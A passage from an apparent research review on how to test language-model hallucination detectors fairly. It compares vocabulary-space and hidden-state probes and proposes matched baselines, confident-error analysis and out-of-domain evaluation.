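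Detectors of unsupported claims and detectors of factual errors aren't interchangeable. Probes trained on the correctness of short answers, without any source text, scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. Those probes also used different layers and lower numerical precision, which may account for some of the gap. But the result gives no reason to expect a detector trained for one meaning of "hallucination" to work well for another.

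### What a fair test would need

A fair test of vocabulary-space features would use answers that the tested model generated itself, as in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had models respond to questions and tasks from 17 datasets, including code, mathematics and tool use, and scored 16 detectors on the same responses. GPT-4o mini labelled each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The researchers left out the abstentions, which prevents a detector from raising its score by recognising refusals. They found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable scores but didn't reliably improve detection.

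The next step is to compare the vocabulary-space and hidden-state classifiers on equal terms. Both should read the same layers and token positions, including each block's separate output if either uses it. They should also be the same type of classifier, each with regularisation tuned on separate validation data. In *Grounding Probes*, tuning the regularisation of probes on the full hidden state raised their test AUROCs from 0.79–0.85 to 0.89–0.90. An untuned hidden-state probe could therefore make projection look useful when it isn't.

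Several simpler baselines are needed as well.

| Baseline | Information available to it | What it would mean if the detector did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The hidden state at the last prompt token, or the subject's popularity | The detector may be measuring difficulty |
| Answer text | Length and wording, without the model's internals | The detector may be measuring style |
| Output probabilities | Last-layer distributions at the same positions | Projecting earlier layers adds nothing useful |
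| Hidden states | The same layers and positions, without projection | Projection doesn't improve detection |

Researchers need to score detectors separately on confident errors. They could match each wrong answer with correct answers that had a similar output probability and entropy, then measure AUROC within the matched group. This takes a lot of data. If a model got 30 per cent of 5,000 questions wrong and 16 per cent of those errors were confident, as in Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama 3, there would be only 240 confident errors. An AUROC of 0.70 would then have a margin of error of roughly 0.04, larger than many of the differences between detectors.

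The final test should use subjects and task formats that were absent from training. Training on trivia and testing on medical questions changes the subject, but the answers may still be short and factual. Testing on summaries or long explanations changes the format too. The researchers should set the layers, the regularisation and the threshold for flagging an answer before they see the new data. AUROC alone wouldn't show whether that threshold flags far too many correct answers in the new domain.

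Most tests of vocabulary-space detectors have used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including TriLens, which used models with 7 to 9 billion. CH-Wang et al. and Haller et al. included models with 70 billion, but mainly studied hidden-state probes. The same entropy patterns may not appear in much larger models, or in models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

Only someone with access to a model's weights or internal states could run this test. An outside user of a closed model could instead run its answers through an open model, as *Grounding Probes* does with responses from GPT-4. But without a source text, the open model could only check the answers against what it learned in training, which may contain the same mistakes.
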